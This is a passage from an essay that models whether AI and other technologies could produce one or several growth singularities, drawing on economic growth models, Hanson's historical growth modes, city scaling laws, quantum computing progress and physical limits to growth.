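These equations overstate growth because they ignore that ideas get harder to find. We can include this effect by using the exponents *p* and *b* from the research formula. The growth rate of *x* becomes c·y^p·x^(−b), and the growth rate of *y* is the same with *x* and *y* swapped. If each technology has its own *p* and *b*, growth accelerates when the product of the two *p* values exceeds the product of the two *b* values. With p = 0.6 and b = 0.5 for both, either trend would slow down if the other stood still, but together they accelerate. Strong help in one direction can also make up for weak help in the other. With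 *p* values of 0.9 and 0.3 and the same *b*, growth still accelerates because 0.9 × 0.3 is more than 0.5 × 0.5.

Sandberg describes an economic model with the same property. New ideas come from past ideas and from capital, each raised to some power. Growth becomes explosive if the two powers add up to more than 1. Powers of 0.7 and 0.5 are enough together, although neither would be enough alone.

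### Trends that only supply each other

Many industries depend on each other in a weaker way. A steelworks needs machines and a machine factory needs steel, but a delivery of steel doesn't make the factory's engineers any cleverer. Sandberg covers this case with an input–output model, in which every sector buys from the others and reinvests what it produces. The sectors settle down to exponential growth at a single shared rate, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix describing who needs what from whom. Take

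dx/dt = 0.02·x + 0.06·y and dy/dt = 0.06·x + 0.07·y

Alone, *x* would grow by 2% a year and *y* by 7%. When each supplies the other, both end up growing by 11% a year, with *y* 1.5 times as large as *x*. The doubling time settles at 6.3 years, so there is no singularity, however many sectors we add. If *x* supplies *y* but gets nothing back, they no longer share a growth rate, and *x* continues to grow at 2%.

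The two kinds of coupling differ in whether *x* adds to *y* or multiplies *y*'s growth. A tonne of steel used in one machine is not available for another, so the same delivery matters less as the machine industry grows. A better design can improve every machine, however many are built.

A model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lies on the border between the two. Machines do all the research, and the economy's output pays for more machines. Leaving out constants, ideas *A* and capital *K* follow

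dA/dt = K·A^φ and dK/dt = A

When φ = 0, ideas and capital each help produce the other, but existing ideas don't make research more productive, and both grow exponentially. When φ = 0.1, existing ideas make research slightly more productive, and ideas and capital become infinite on the same date. When φ is negative because good ideas are running out, growth is slower than exponential. These three economies can look much the same for years, but whether ideas and capital reach a singularity together or not at all depends on φ, which is hard to measure.

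### One trend driving another

Artificial intelligence might speed up another field without getting much help in return. Suppose AI follows x = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time *T*, and sets the growth rate of the other field, *y*:

(dy/dt)/y = c·x^m

The exponent *m* measures how strongly the other field responds. If *m* is 1, doubling *x* doubles the growth rate of *y*. If *m* is 0.5, it takes a fourfold increase in *x* to do that. Adding up the growth from the start until *T* gives

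ln(y/y₀) = c·T^(1−m) / (1 − m)

as long as *m* is below 1. With c = 0.35, T = 4 years and m = 0.5, this is 1.4, so *y* grows about fourfold while *x* goes to infinity. It would have doubled in those four years anyway if *x* had stayed at its starting level. If *m* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and *y* becomes infinite on the same date as *x*.

That last result is less dramatic than it sounds, because with m = 1 and the same *c* and *T*, *y* has grown only 13-fold by one day before the date, and the formula for *x* must have failed by then.

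What *x* does afterwards can matter more. If it levels off at 100 times its starting value and m = 0.5, *y* will grow ten times as fast as it did at first, doubling in less than five months instead of four years. The other field has broken from its old trend, but would not have without AI. Under the counting rule, this is still one singularity unless a period of steady growth separates the two breaks.

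Aghion and colleagues have a similar model of superintelligence. Intelligence improves itself until it becomes infinite, and physical technology improves at a rate proportional to intelligence raised to some power. They conclude that physical technology will explode too whenever this power is above zero. That conclusion is too strong if capital and labour stay fixed, because physical technology then reaches infinity only if the power is at least as large as *e*, the exponent in the growth law of intelligence. With *e* = 1 and a power of 0.5, intelligence becomes infinite but physical technology improves by only a finite amount. They also allow for a firm physical limit, which physical technology could not pass with any amount of intelligence.

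### When the slowest input sets the pace

In the models so far, a fast trend can make up for a slow one, but in practice it often can't. A better engine doesn't help a car that is missing a wheel. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, slow growth in any essential input can limit the growth of total output.

Suppose research needs thinking and experiments, each accounts for half the cost, and the elasticity is 0.5. If thinking increases by a factor *a* and experiments by a factor *b* (here just a quantity, not the exponent from before), useful research effort increases by

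2 / (1/a + 1/b)

A hundred times as much thinking with the same number of experiments gives 1.98 times as much research, and infinite thinking gives exactly twice as much. If thinking became infinite in 2035 and experiments in 2045, research would not become infinite until 2045. So if several inputs each have their own singularity, anything that needs all of them has only one, which occurs when the last input becomes infinite.

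Aghion and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole economy, where growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Computing is the best-known exponential trend, and computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly. Economic growth has not accelerated in that time.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what would happen if machines suddenly did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy and σ is the elasticity, output is multiplied by

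(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Workers earn about two thirds of all income, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work that a computer could do.

| Elasticity σ | Gain from infinitely good software (2%) | Gain from infinitely good cognitive work (one third) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
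| 1 | No limit | No limit |

At the value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, a complete singularity in cognitive work would make the economy less than a fifth richer, about as much as a decade of ordinary growth would. But the calculation keeps the list of automated tasks fixed and leaves out any discoveries that unlimited cognitive work might produce.

In their full model, automation spreads and also speeds up research. If machines keep improving relative to workers as they have in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

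In the slower scenario, the paths that end in an explosion and in near-stagnation are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, because the outcome depends on the last few tasks. We therefore cannot tell from past growth data which path we are on.

Some of the measurements behind the model are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". On their main figures, if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in business productivity since then would have been lost. With an elasticity of 0.1, the figure drops to 57%. In both cases, most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks rather than improving them at old ones.

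*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of a weak link. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Charles Jones concludes that the large gains will come only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such links. He still expects the technology to matter a great deal. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes him saying that AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era".

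### Why others still expect an explosion

The most direct reply is that people work to remove bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, which improves all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, improving the slowest task earns the most money, so companies would direct their research there. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number can grow as fast as investment allows, and he doubts that the parameters of research will stay the same once AI does much of it. He admits that proposing these extensions is much easier than modeling them.

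In the formula for thinking and experiments, directing effort at the bottleneck means raising *b* instead of *a*. This works if clever people or machines can find a way to speed up experiments or do without them, but not if the delay comes from something like the time a tumour takes to grow back.

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario in the version discussed there. The forecasts differ mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

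Economists have also built models in which growth explodes. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), output can be invested in more AI workers. Growth explodes because everyone can use the same ideas at once, so doubling all other inputs more than doubles output. This has not caused an explosion so far because nobody can double the number of human workers by investing.

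Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study a network of fields that help each other's research. Growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The first is technological, with discoveries in one field helping research in others, and the second is financial, with higher output paying for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, a singularity arrives within six years if machines do all software research and just 5% of the research in other fields. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

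Jones and Tonetti's results also depend on that condition, so the two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. They disagree about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks and whether there are any that machines won't take over. The same family of models allows for a timeline of either six years or half a century.

Bottlenecks might even determine whether AI software can break before the chips it runs on. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives the conditions for an explosion in software alone. If researchers and computing power can easily replace each other, *p* has to exceed *b*, as in the previous section. If they can't, *b* has to be negative, which means that ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves. That is hard to believe, because a constant number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion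 without any AI. So if computing power is a bottleneck of this kind, an explosion in software would require more chips, and the two trends would break together if they broke at all.

### A century in a decade

Good and Vinge both imply that machine intelligence would advance all other technologies too, because invention is a task for intelligence. In the models' terms, they assume strong coupling and no lasting bottleneck. Recent writers who also expect powerful AI are often more cautious about how fast other technologies would follow.

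William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They base this on how much faster AI research effort is growing than the number of human researchers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had made a similar forecast in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He rejected the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world in days, because cells and animals take time to grow, data may be missing, and laws and habits slow things down. He thought intelligence could find ways around many of these obstacles, but that doing so would take time.

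We can check what a century in a decade would require. For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti assume that doubling research effort doubles the growth rate of ideas (p = 1), and that each doubling of the stock of ideas makes growth eight times harder (b = 3). Suppose that ideas have been growing by 1% a year because research effort has been growing by 3%. If effort suddenly jumps and then goes on growing by 3% a year from its new level, the next hundred years of progress take this long:

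| Jump in research effort | Time for a century of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 100 years |
| 2-fold | 79 years |
| 55-fold | 10 years |
| 100-fold | 6 years |

A hundredfold jump in research effort would therefore be more than enough, even though ideas get harder to find very quickly in this example. But if AI supplies a hundred times as much thinking without more experiments, the earlier formula gives only a 1.98-fold jump in effort, and the century's progress takes 79 years. To fit it into a decade, laboratories would need to run at least 27 times as many experiments or learn at least 27 times as much from them. The forecast by MacAskill and Moorhouse thus depends more on whether AI can multiply or replace experiments than on how clever it becomes.

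Fields where progress depends almost entirely on thinking would speed up first, and others would follow as machines removed their bottlenecks. The trends might then break in different years, as they would if each technology led to its own singularity, even though all the breaks had the same cause.

### Different places, different paths

Law and culture could separate the dates further. Rick Searle imagines different countries reaching different singularities in *Could more than one singularity happen at the same time?*, a post on the blog Utopia or Dystopia. China might pursue the genetics of intelligence, which history and religion make unattractive in Europe and the United States. Japan, with too few workers and little immigration, might concentrate on robots. Strict rules on testing medicines might push drugs that improve thinking towards countries with looser rules. Searle is deeply sceptical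 of the singularity in general and calls the exercise a flight of fancy.

He also gives two reasons why the first singularity might prevent the others. A country that makes an early breakthrough in AI would put more money and talent into it, so genetic enhancement might never catch up. The new intelligences might also refuse to create their own successors. He questions, for example, whether superintelligent biological humans would work on machines that would make them obsolete.

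Under the counting rule, Searle's singularities would be separate even if they came in the same year, because each could happen without the other. But his examples move at very different speeds. A child born after genetic selection today would need more than twenty years to become a researcher, while developers can copy a new AI model in minutes. A law may also keep a technology out of one country for a time, but it can't easily keep out discoveries made elsewhere, which weakens the separation his scenario requires.

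Searle took up the subject after hearing an interview with the economist James Miller, author of *Singularity Rising*. According to Searle, Miller argues that there are so many ways to create an intelligence greater than ours that at least one is likely to work. If computers fail, genetics might succeed. This argument concerns the chance of getting at least one singularity, though people can easily mistake it for an argument for many.

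Suppose there are four independent paths to a singularity, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The chance that two or more succeed is only 35%, and even then there may be just one singularity if the first success makes the other paths irrelevant. Independence is also a strong assumption, because a war or a worldwide ban on research could block all four paths at once. Having many paths helps much less if they share such risks.

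### Mathematics, medicine and materials

Mathematics should respond to AI sooner than most sciences, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check many of the results. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs, tests them and improves the best ones. On more than fifty open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about three quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

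AlphaEvolve also gives a rare measurement of coupling in the other direction. It made one important calculation in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only about 1% because the rest of the training took as long as before.

In medicine, AI has shortened the search for drugs much more than the testing of them. Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to choose the target and molecule for rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, using AI for both. More than four years then passed before the company published results from a mid-stage trial in June 2025, so most of the wait would have remained even if the search had been instant. In the twelve-week trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost some. Approval usually requires a much larger trial.

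Choosing better drug candidates could help more than running trials faster. About 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed. If AI could raise that to 20%, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines, even if no trial became shorter. Approvals have not jumped yet, with the US Food and Drug Administration approving 53 new drugs in 2020 and 50 in 2024. This is only weak evidence against a speed-up, because most drugs that began with recent AI tools would still have been in trials.

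Materials science has a similar gap between proposing materials and making them. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted that about 380,000 new crystals would be stable. Laboratories had independently made 736 of them by then, about 0.2%. Even once made, a crystal is useful only if it conducts, stores energy or resists heat better than existing materials, and a factory can produce it cheaply.

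The evidence that AI had overcome this seemed good until May 2025, when MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data behind *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The 2024 preprint, by an MIT doctoral student, had reported that researchers at a large company discovered 44% more materials with an AI tool. METR estimates that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled, but there seems to be no comparable measurement for biology or materials, so how strongly AI progress speeds up other sciences remains mostly a guess.

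All of these fields, including AI, need energy, and its supply grows slowly. The best gas power plants already turn more than 60% of the energy in their fuel into electricity, so no discovery could make them even twice as efficient. More power therefore requires more plants and lines. *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) projects that data centres' electricity use will more than double between 2024 and 2030. A data centre takes two or three years to build, but a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight, and much of that time is spent getting permits.

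## Can one singularity follow another?

Even if every technology breaks from its old trend at the same time, a second singularity could come later. Growth might settle at a new, faster pace and then speed up again. The number of singularities would then depend on how often growth changes pace, not on how many exponential trends there are.

### Hunting, farming and industry

The best-known argument that one singularity can follow another comes from the history of the world economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Most of his 54 data points come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who estimated early output from population, since income per person hardly changed for most of history.

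Hanson assumes that each era has its own constant doubling time. If *x* is the output of the old mode of growth and *y* that of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The exponent *a* sets how sharply one mode replaces the other. At *a* = 1, the two add up. If *a* is large, the new mode takes over almost at once, and if *a* is close to zero, the change is very gradual. The best fit gives *a* = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two modes that competed for the same land, and *a* = 0.094 for the much smoother change from farming to industry.

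| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Growth of output in this mode | Faster than the previous mode by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 480-fold | |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 190-fold | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 590-fold | 144 times |

If the next jump were as large as one of these, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow almost seven-million-fold in a year.

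Hanson also explains why most exponential trends never cause such a jump. Many sectors grow much faster than the economy around them, but nearly all slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, a fast-growing sector changes the economy so deeply that everything else starts to grow at its pace. Farming populations grew exponentially for several thousand years before they dominated. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. The next mode may therefore already exist as a small sector with a short doubling time, but many such sectors will never become a mode.

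### How much two jumps can show

Three modes give only two jumps, a very small sample. If the sizes of such jumps follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from 12 years, which would not be a speed-up, to about 50 minutes.

Hanson adds a third jump by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, so the change to hunting was a 152-fold speed-up. With this jump, the same calculation gives a range of three days to eight weeks. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from assuming that brain size and economic output belong in one series, though Hanson says they are not directly comparable.

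The forecast also depends on the formula. Hanson's simple sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. It adds a mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, and gives industry a doubling time of 15 years. The jumps then differ greatly in size, and the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) had already given a similar range, from one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

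Steady acceleration is the main alternative to separate growth modes. Cold Takes' *a note on historical economic growth* points out that either could produce the short, fast modern era. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10% and became infinite in 2004. His preferred model has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three, but the usual penalty for extra parameters is much too small to offset its better fit. However, the comparison is less decisive than it looks because neighbouring errors are not independent, as in the information-technology series. Only two of the 54 data points date from before 10,000 BC, and those two cover more than 99% of the period.

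Growth can also roughly follow a hyperbola without being smooth. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that published a study of long-run growth, notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. Growth that accelerates in bursts would look much like a few separate growth modes.

More than twenty years of newer data now provide a test. Hanson's preferred formula implies that world output should have grown 3.8-fold between 2000 and 2025, and the sum of four exponentials implies about threefold growth. Output actually grew a little more than twofold. If the industrial economy really doubles about every 20 years, the last jump in growth rate was only 45-fold, and another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about five months.

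The date of the next jump is even less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. Hanson got 2067 and 2075 by counting doublings differently. When he tested the method using only data up to 1900, his preferred model would have placed the industrial transition in 2060, forty years later than with the full data.

History supports counting farming and industry as two separate transitions, but we can't tell from those two whether there will be another.

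### Cities that must keep innovating

A model of city growth leads to a sequence in another way, with each new period of growth heading for a finite-time singularity of its own. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes in the United States, Europe and China. The group included the physicist Geoffrey West, who later made the idea widely known. They found that many quantities follow the formula

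Y = Y₀·N^β

where *N* is a city's population and Y₀ a constant. For roads, cables and petrol stations, β is about 0.8, so larger cities need less of them per person. For wages, patents and serious crimes it lies between 1.1 and 1.3. With the value of 1.12 for American wages, a city twice as large pays about 9% more per person.

Suppose that *Y* is what a city produces in a year, that each inhabitant costs *R* a year to maintain, and that adding an inhabitant costs *E*. Whatever remains after upkeep pays for growth:

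dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

If β is below 1, the population levels off, and if it equals 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1 and the city produces more than its upkeep costs, growth is faster than exponential and reaches infinity after

T = −E / ((β − 1)·R) · ln(1 − u)

where *u* is the share of production that upkeep takes at the start.

Resources must run short before then. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that the city will stagnate and collapse unless a major innovation starts a new cycle. They conclude that *T* shrinks as the starting population grows, so a growing city needs innovations at ever shorter intervals.

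This example uses β = 1.15 and E/R = 20 years, roughly the time a person needs to become productive. A city of one million that spends half its production on upkeep grows by about 5% a year at first. It reaches eight million after 32 years, when a shortage stops its growth and an innovation restarts it.

| Cycle | Population at the start | Production divided by upkeep | Growth rate at the start | Infinite after |
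|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 million | 2.0 | 5% a year | 92 years |
| Second, with the same costs | 8 million | 2.7 | 9% a year | 61 years |
| Second, if *R* and *E* have doubled | 8 million | 1.4 | 2% a year | 176 years |

The second cycle is shorter, as Bettencourt and colleagues say, but only if the costs stay the same. In that case the singularity is delayed only by the length of the pause, because the city would have had the same 61 years left without the shortage (32 + 61 is about 92, after rounding). A longer delay requires a change in the city's costs or productivity, and the next cycle can then be longer than the last. The equation alone doesn't prove that innovations must come ever faster.

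Bettencourt and colleagues tested the idea on New York, whose population grew in bursts of acceleration that became shorter over time. Their formula fits these bursts with β = 1.09. At that value, a tenfold larger population shortens a cycle by only about a fifth, which is hard to detect in the history of one city. New York has also departed from the pattern, growing only from 7.9 million inhabitants in 1950 to 8.8 million in 2020, which looks more like an S-curve.

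Later researchers questioned the scaling itself. In 2011 the statistician Cosma Shalizi reanalysed income and output in American cities and could not distinguish the power law from other curves, including a logarithmic one. He also objected to using city totals, because total wages would track population closely even if wages per person had nothing to do with city size, so a tight fit is unsurprising. In 2015 Elsa Arcaute and colleagues drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in many different ways. They found that most quantities rose in simple proportion to population, and where they did not, β often changed with the boundaries. These changes matter here because there is a singularity only if β is above 1.

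The growth equation also holds only if a single city, as it grows, follows the curve that different cities form at one date. In 2018 Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy tracked traffic delays in about a hundred American cities over three decades and found that individual cities did not follow that curve. Large cities may well be more productive per person, but that is weak evidence that any one of them would reach a finite-time singularity.

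Even if the model is right, its cycles don't count as separate singularities under the counting rule. Each cycle depends on the growth before it, and the doubling time keeps shrinking within every cycle, so no period of steady growth separates them.

### A second singularity from quantum computers

Michael Nielsen, a quantum computing expert, suggested a much faster sequence at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from the event that he imagined a first wave of AIs, running on ordinary computers, learning to use quantum computing and building a second wave of better, quantum AIs. This might happen only a few hours after the first singularity. People would already have lost track of events, and now the first AIs would be unable to understand their successors.

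A quantum computer stores information in qubits. A full description of *n* qubits can require 2^n numbers, so every added qubit can double the work of simulating them on an ordinary computer. In an email discussion with Hanson in 1998, Nielsen suggested that a quantum machine might be "incomprehensible" in the sense that no ordinary computer that fits in our universe could simulate it. Hanson asked whether that was the sense that mattered for a singularity, and Nielsen said he didn't think so. He was right, because people can predict important things about a system without simulating all of it. For example, they can predict the pressure in a tyre without calculating how each gas molecule moves.

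By late 2026, quantum computers were barely faster than ordinary ones, if at all, even at tasks designed to favour them. In July, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a 70-qubit experiment and said the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era". Ordinary computers soon caught up with experiments of this kind. In *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) reproduced two of them on eight graphics processors. One run took 864 seconds, compared with 870 on the quantum computer, and gave more accurate results.

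The ordinary method may not keep its advantage. For one of the two experiments, it needs 256 gigabytes of memory at 70 qubits but a thousand times as much at 90, which is too much for present clusters. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, argues that quantum computers have already outperformed ordinary ones, although loopholes remain in scaling up the experiments and checking their results.

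Useful quantum computing requires error correction, in which many physical qubits together act as a single, more reliable logical qubit. In October 2026 Quantinuum (2026) reported a record of about five errors per million rounds of storage on its Helios machine. According to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026), a simple operation between two logical qubits went wrong more than ten times as often. Helios has 98 physical qubits, and each logical qubit in the test used up to 37, so it has room for two logical qubits, while known useful applications need around a hundred.

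Errors could fall quickly from here, since each increase in the code's size cut them about twelvefold. Six more increases would reduce them to roughly one in a trillion, and the company projects that a hundred logical qubits of that quality would take about 30,000 physical ones. In December, Quantinuum also reported correcting errors fast enough to guide a running calculation. It plans a fully fault-tolerant machine for 2029, though this is a company's forecast about its own product.

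A working quantum computer would still be much faster only at certain tasks. Measuring *n* qubits yields just *n* bits, so an algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out, which depends on the problem's structure. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists about two dozen problems with good evidence for a large speed-up, including factoring large numbers, simulating molecules and materials, and solving some systems of equations. Most practical problems lack the necessary structure, and even a suitable problem may lose the advantage if loading the data takes too long.

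Many other problems allow only a quadratic speed-up, in which a search through *N* possibilities takes about √N steps. Suppose that each quantum step takes a millisecond, while a million ordinary processors each check one possibility every nanosecond. The quantum computer is then slower for any search of fewer than 10²⁴ possibilities, and at that size both methods take about 32 years. Kammerlander and colleagues therefore think quadratic speed-ups are often unlikely to overcome the overheads of early quantum computers.

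Simulating molecules and materials is the strongest reason to expect wide effects, because drugs, batteries and catalysts all depend on chemistry. Better simulation could remove one bottleneck in these fields, but people would still have to make and test the products. *Mind the gaps* (2025) predicts that useful applications will increase gradually as the machines become able to run longer calculations. Known speed-ups therefore seem too narrow to cause a singularity on their own. Unknown algorithms might have broader uses, and a superintelligence might find them, but this is speculative.

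Nielsen's sequence would count as one singularity in any case. Quantum computers can arrive without superintelligence, but his first wave of AIs has to create the second, and growth would hardly settle down in a few hours.

### How long a sequence could be

Without physical limits, Hanson's pattern would lead to infinitely many modes in a short time. If each mode lasted nine doublings and was 150 times faster than the one before, a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks would last 21 weeks, the next would last 23 hours and the one after that nine minutes. All the remaining modes together would take a few seconds. Hanson considers such an infinite series unreasonable. Sandberg notes that the resets in the city model would also reach a finite-time singularity if they had to keep coming faster.

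Nothing can travel faster than light, which limits the supply of matter and energy. Sandberg points out that after a time *t*, a civilisation expanding in all directions can have reached a volume of at most

4π·c³·t³ / 3

where *c* is the speed of light. This volume grows with the cube of time, so its doubling time lengthens. After 100 years of expansion, the next doubling takes at least 26 years, and after 1,000 years it takes 260.

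The limit would constrain a very fast-growing economy almost at once. The Sun gives off roughly 2 × 10¹³ times as much power as humanity uses, a difference of about 44 doublings. If energy use doubled every 2.3 weeks, it would reach the Sun's entire output in two years. Another 37 doublings would take 20 months and require the output of more than a hundred billion Suns, but light takes over four years to reach the nearest other star.

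Knowledge, culture and other things people value may not need ever more matter and energy, so Sandberg finds it less obvious that they have a ceiling. But a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information. By a formula known as the Bekenstein bound, a system with radius *R* and total energy *E* can store at most

2π·R·E / (ħ·c·ln 2)

bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *R* and *E* no longer have their meanings from the city model. For one kilogram of matter with a radius of one metre, this is about 10⁴³ bits. A 30-terabyte hard drive weighs a little less than a kilogram and would need about 96 more doublings to get there. At one doubling every two years, that would take almost two centuries, and at one every 2.3 weeks, a little over four years.

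These limits leave room for another singularity, but not for an endless series. If energy use grows in proportion to economic output and each growth mode lasts about nine doublings, as in Hanson's history, the 44 doublings left before the economy uses all the Sun's energy are enough for about five more modes. Even five may be too many. If growth speeds up as much with each new mode as it did in the past, the third new mode would have a doubling time of about a minute. Light takes more than eight minutes to get from the Sun to the Earth, so an economy large enough to use most of the Sun's energy would have to double several times before a message could cross it.
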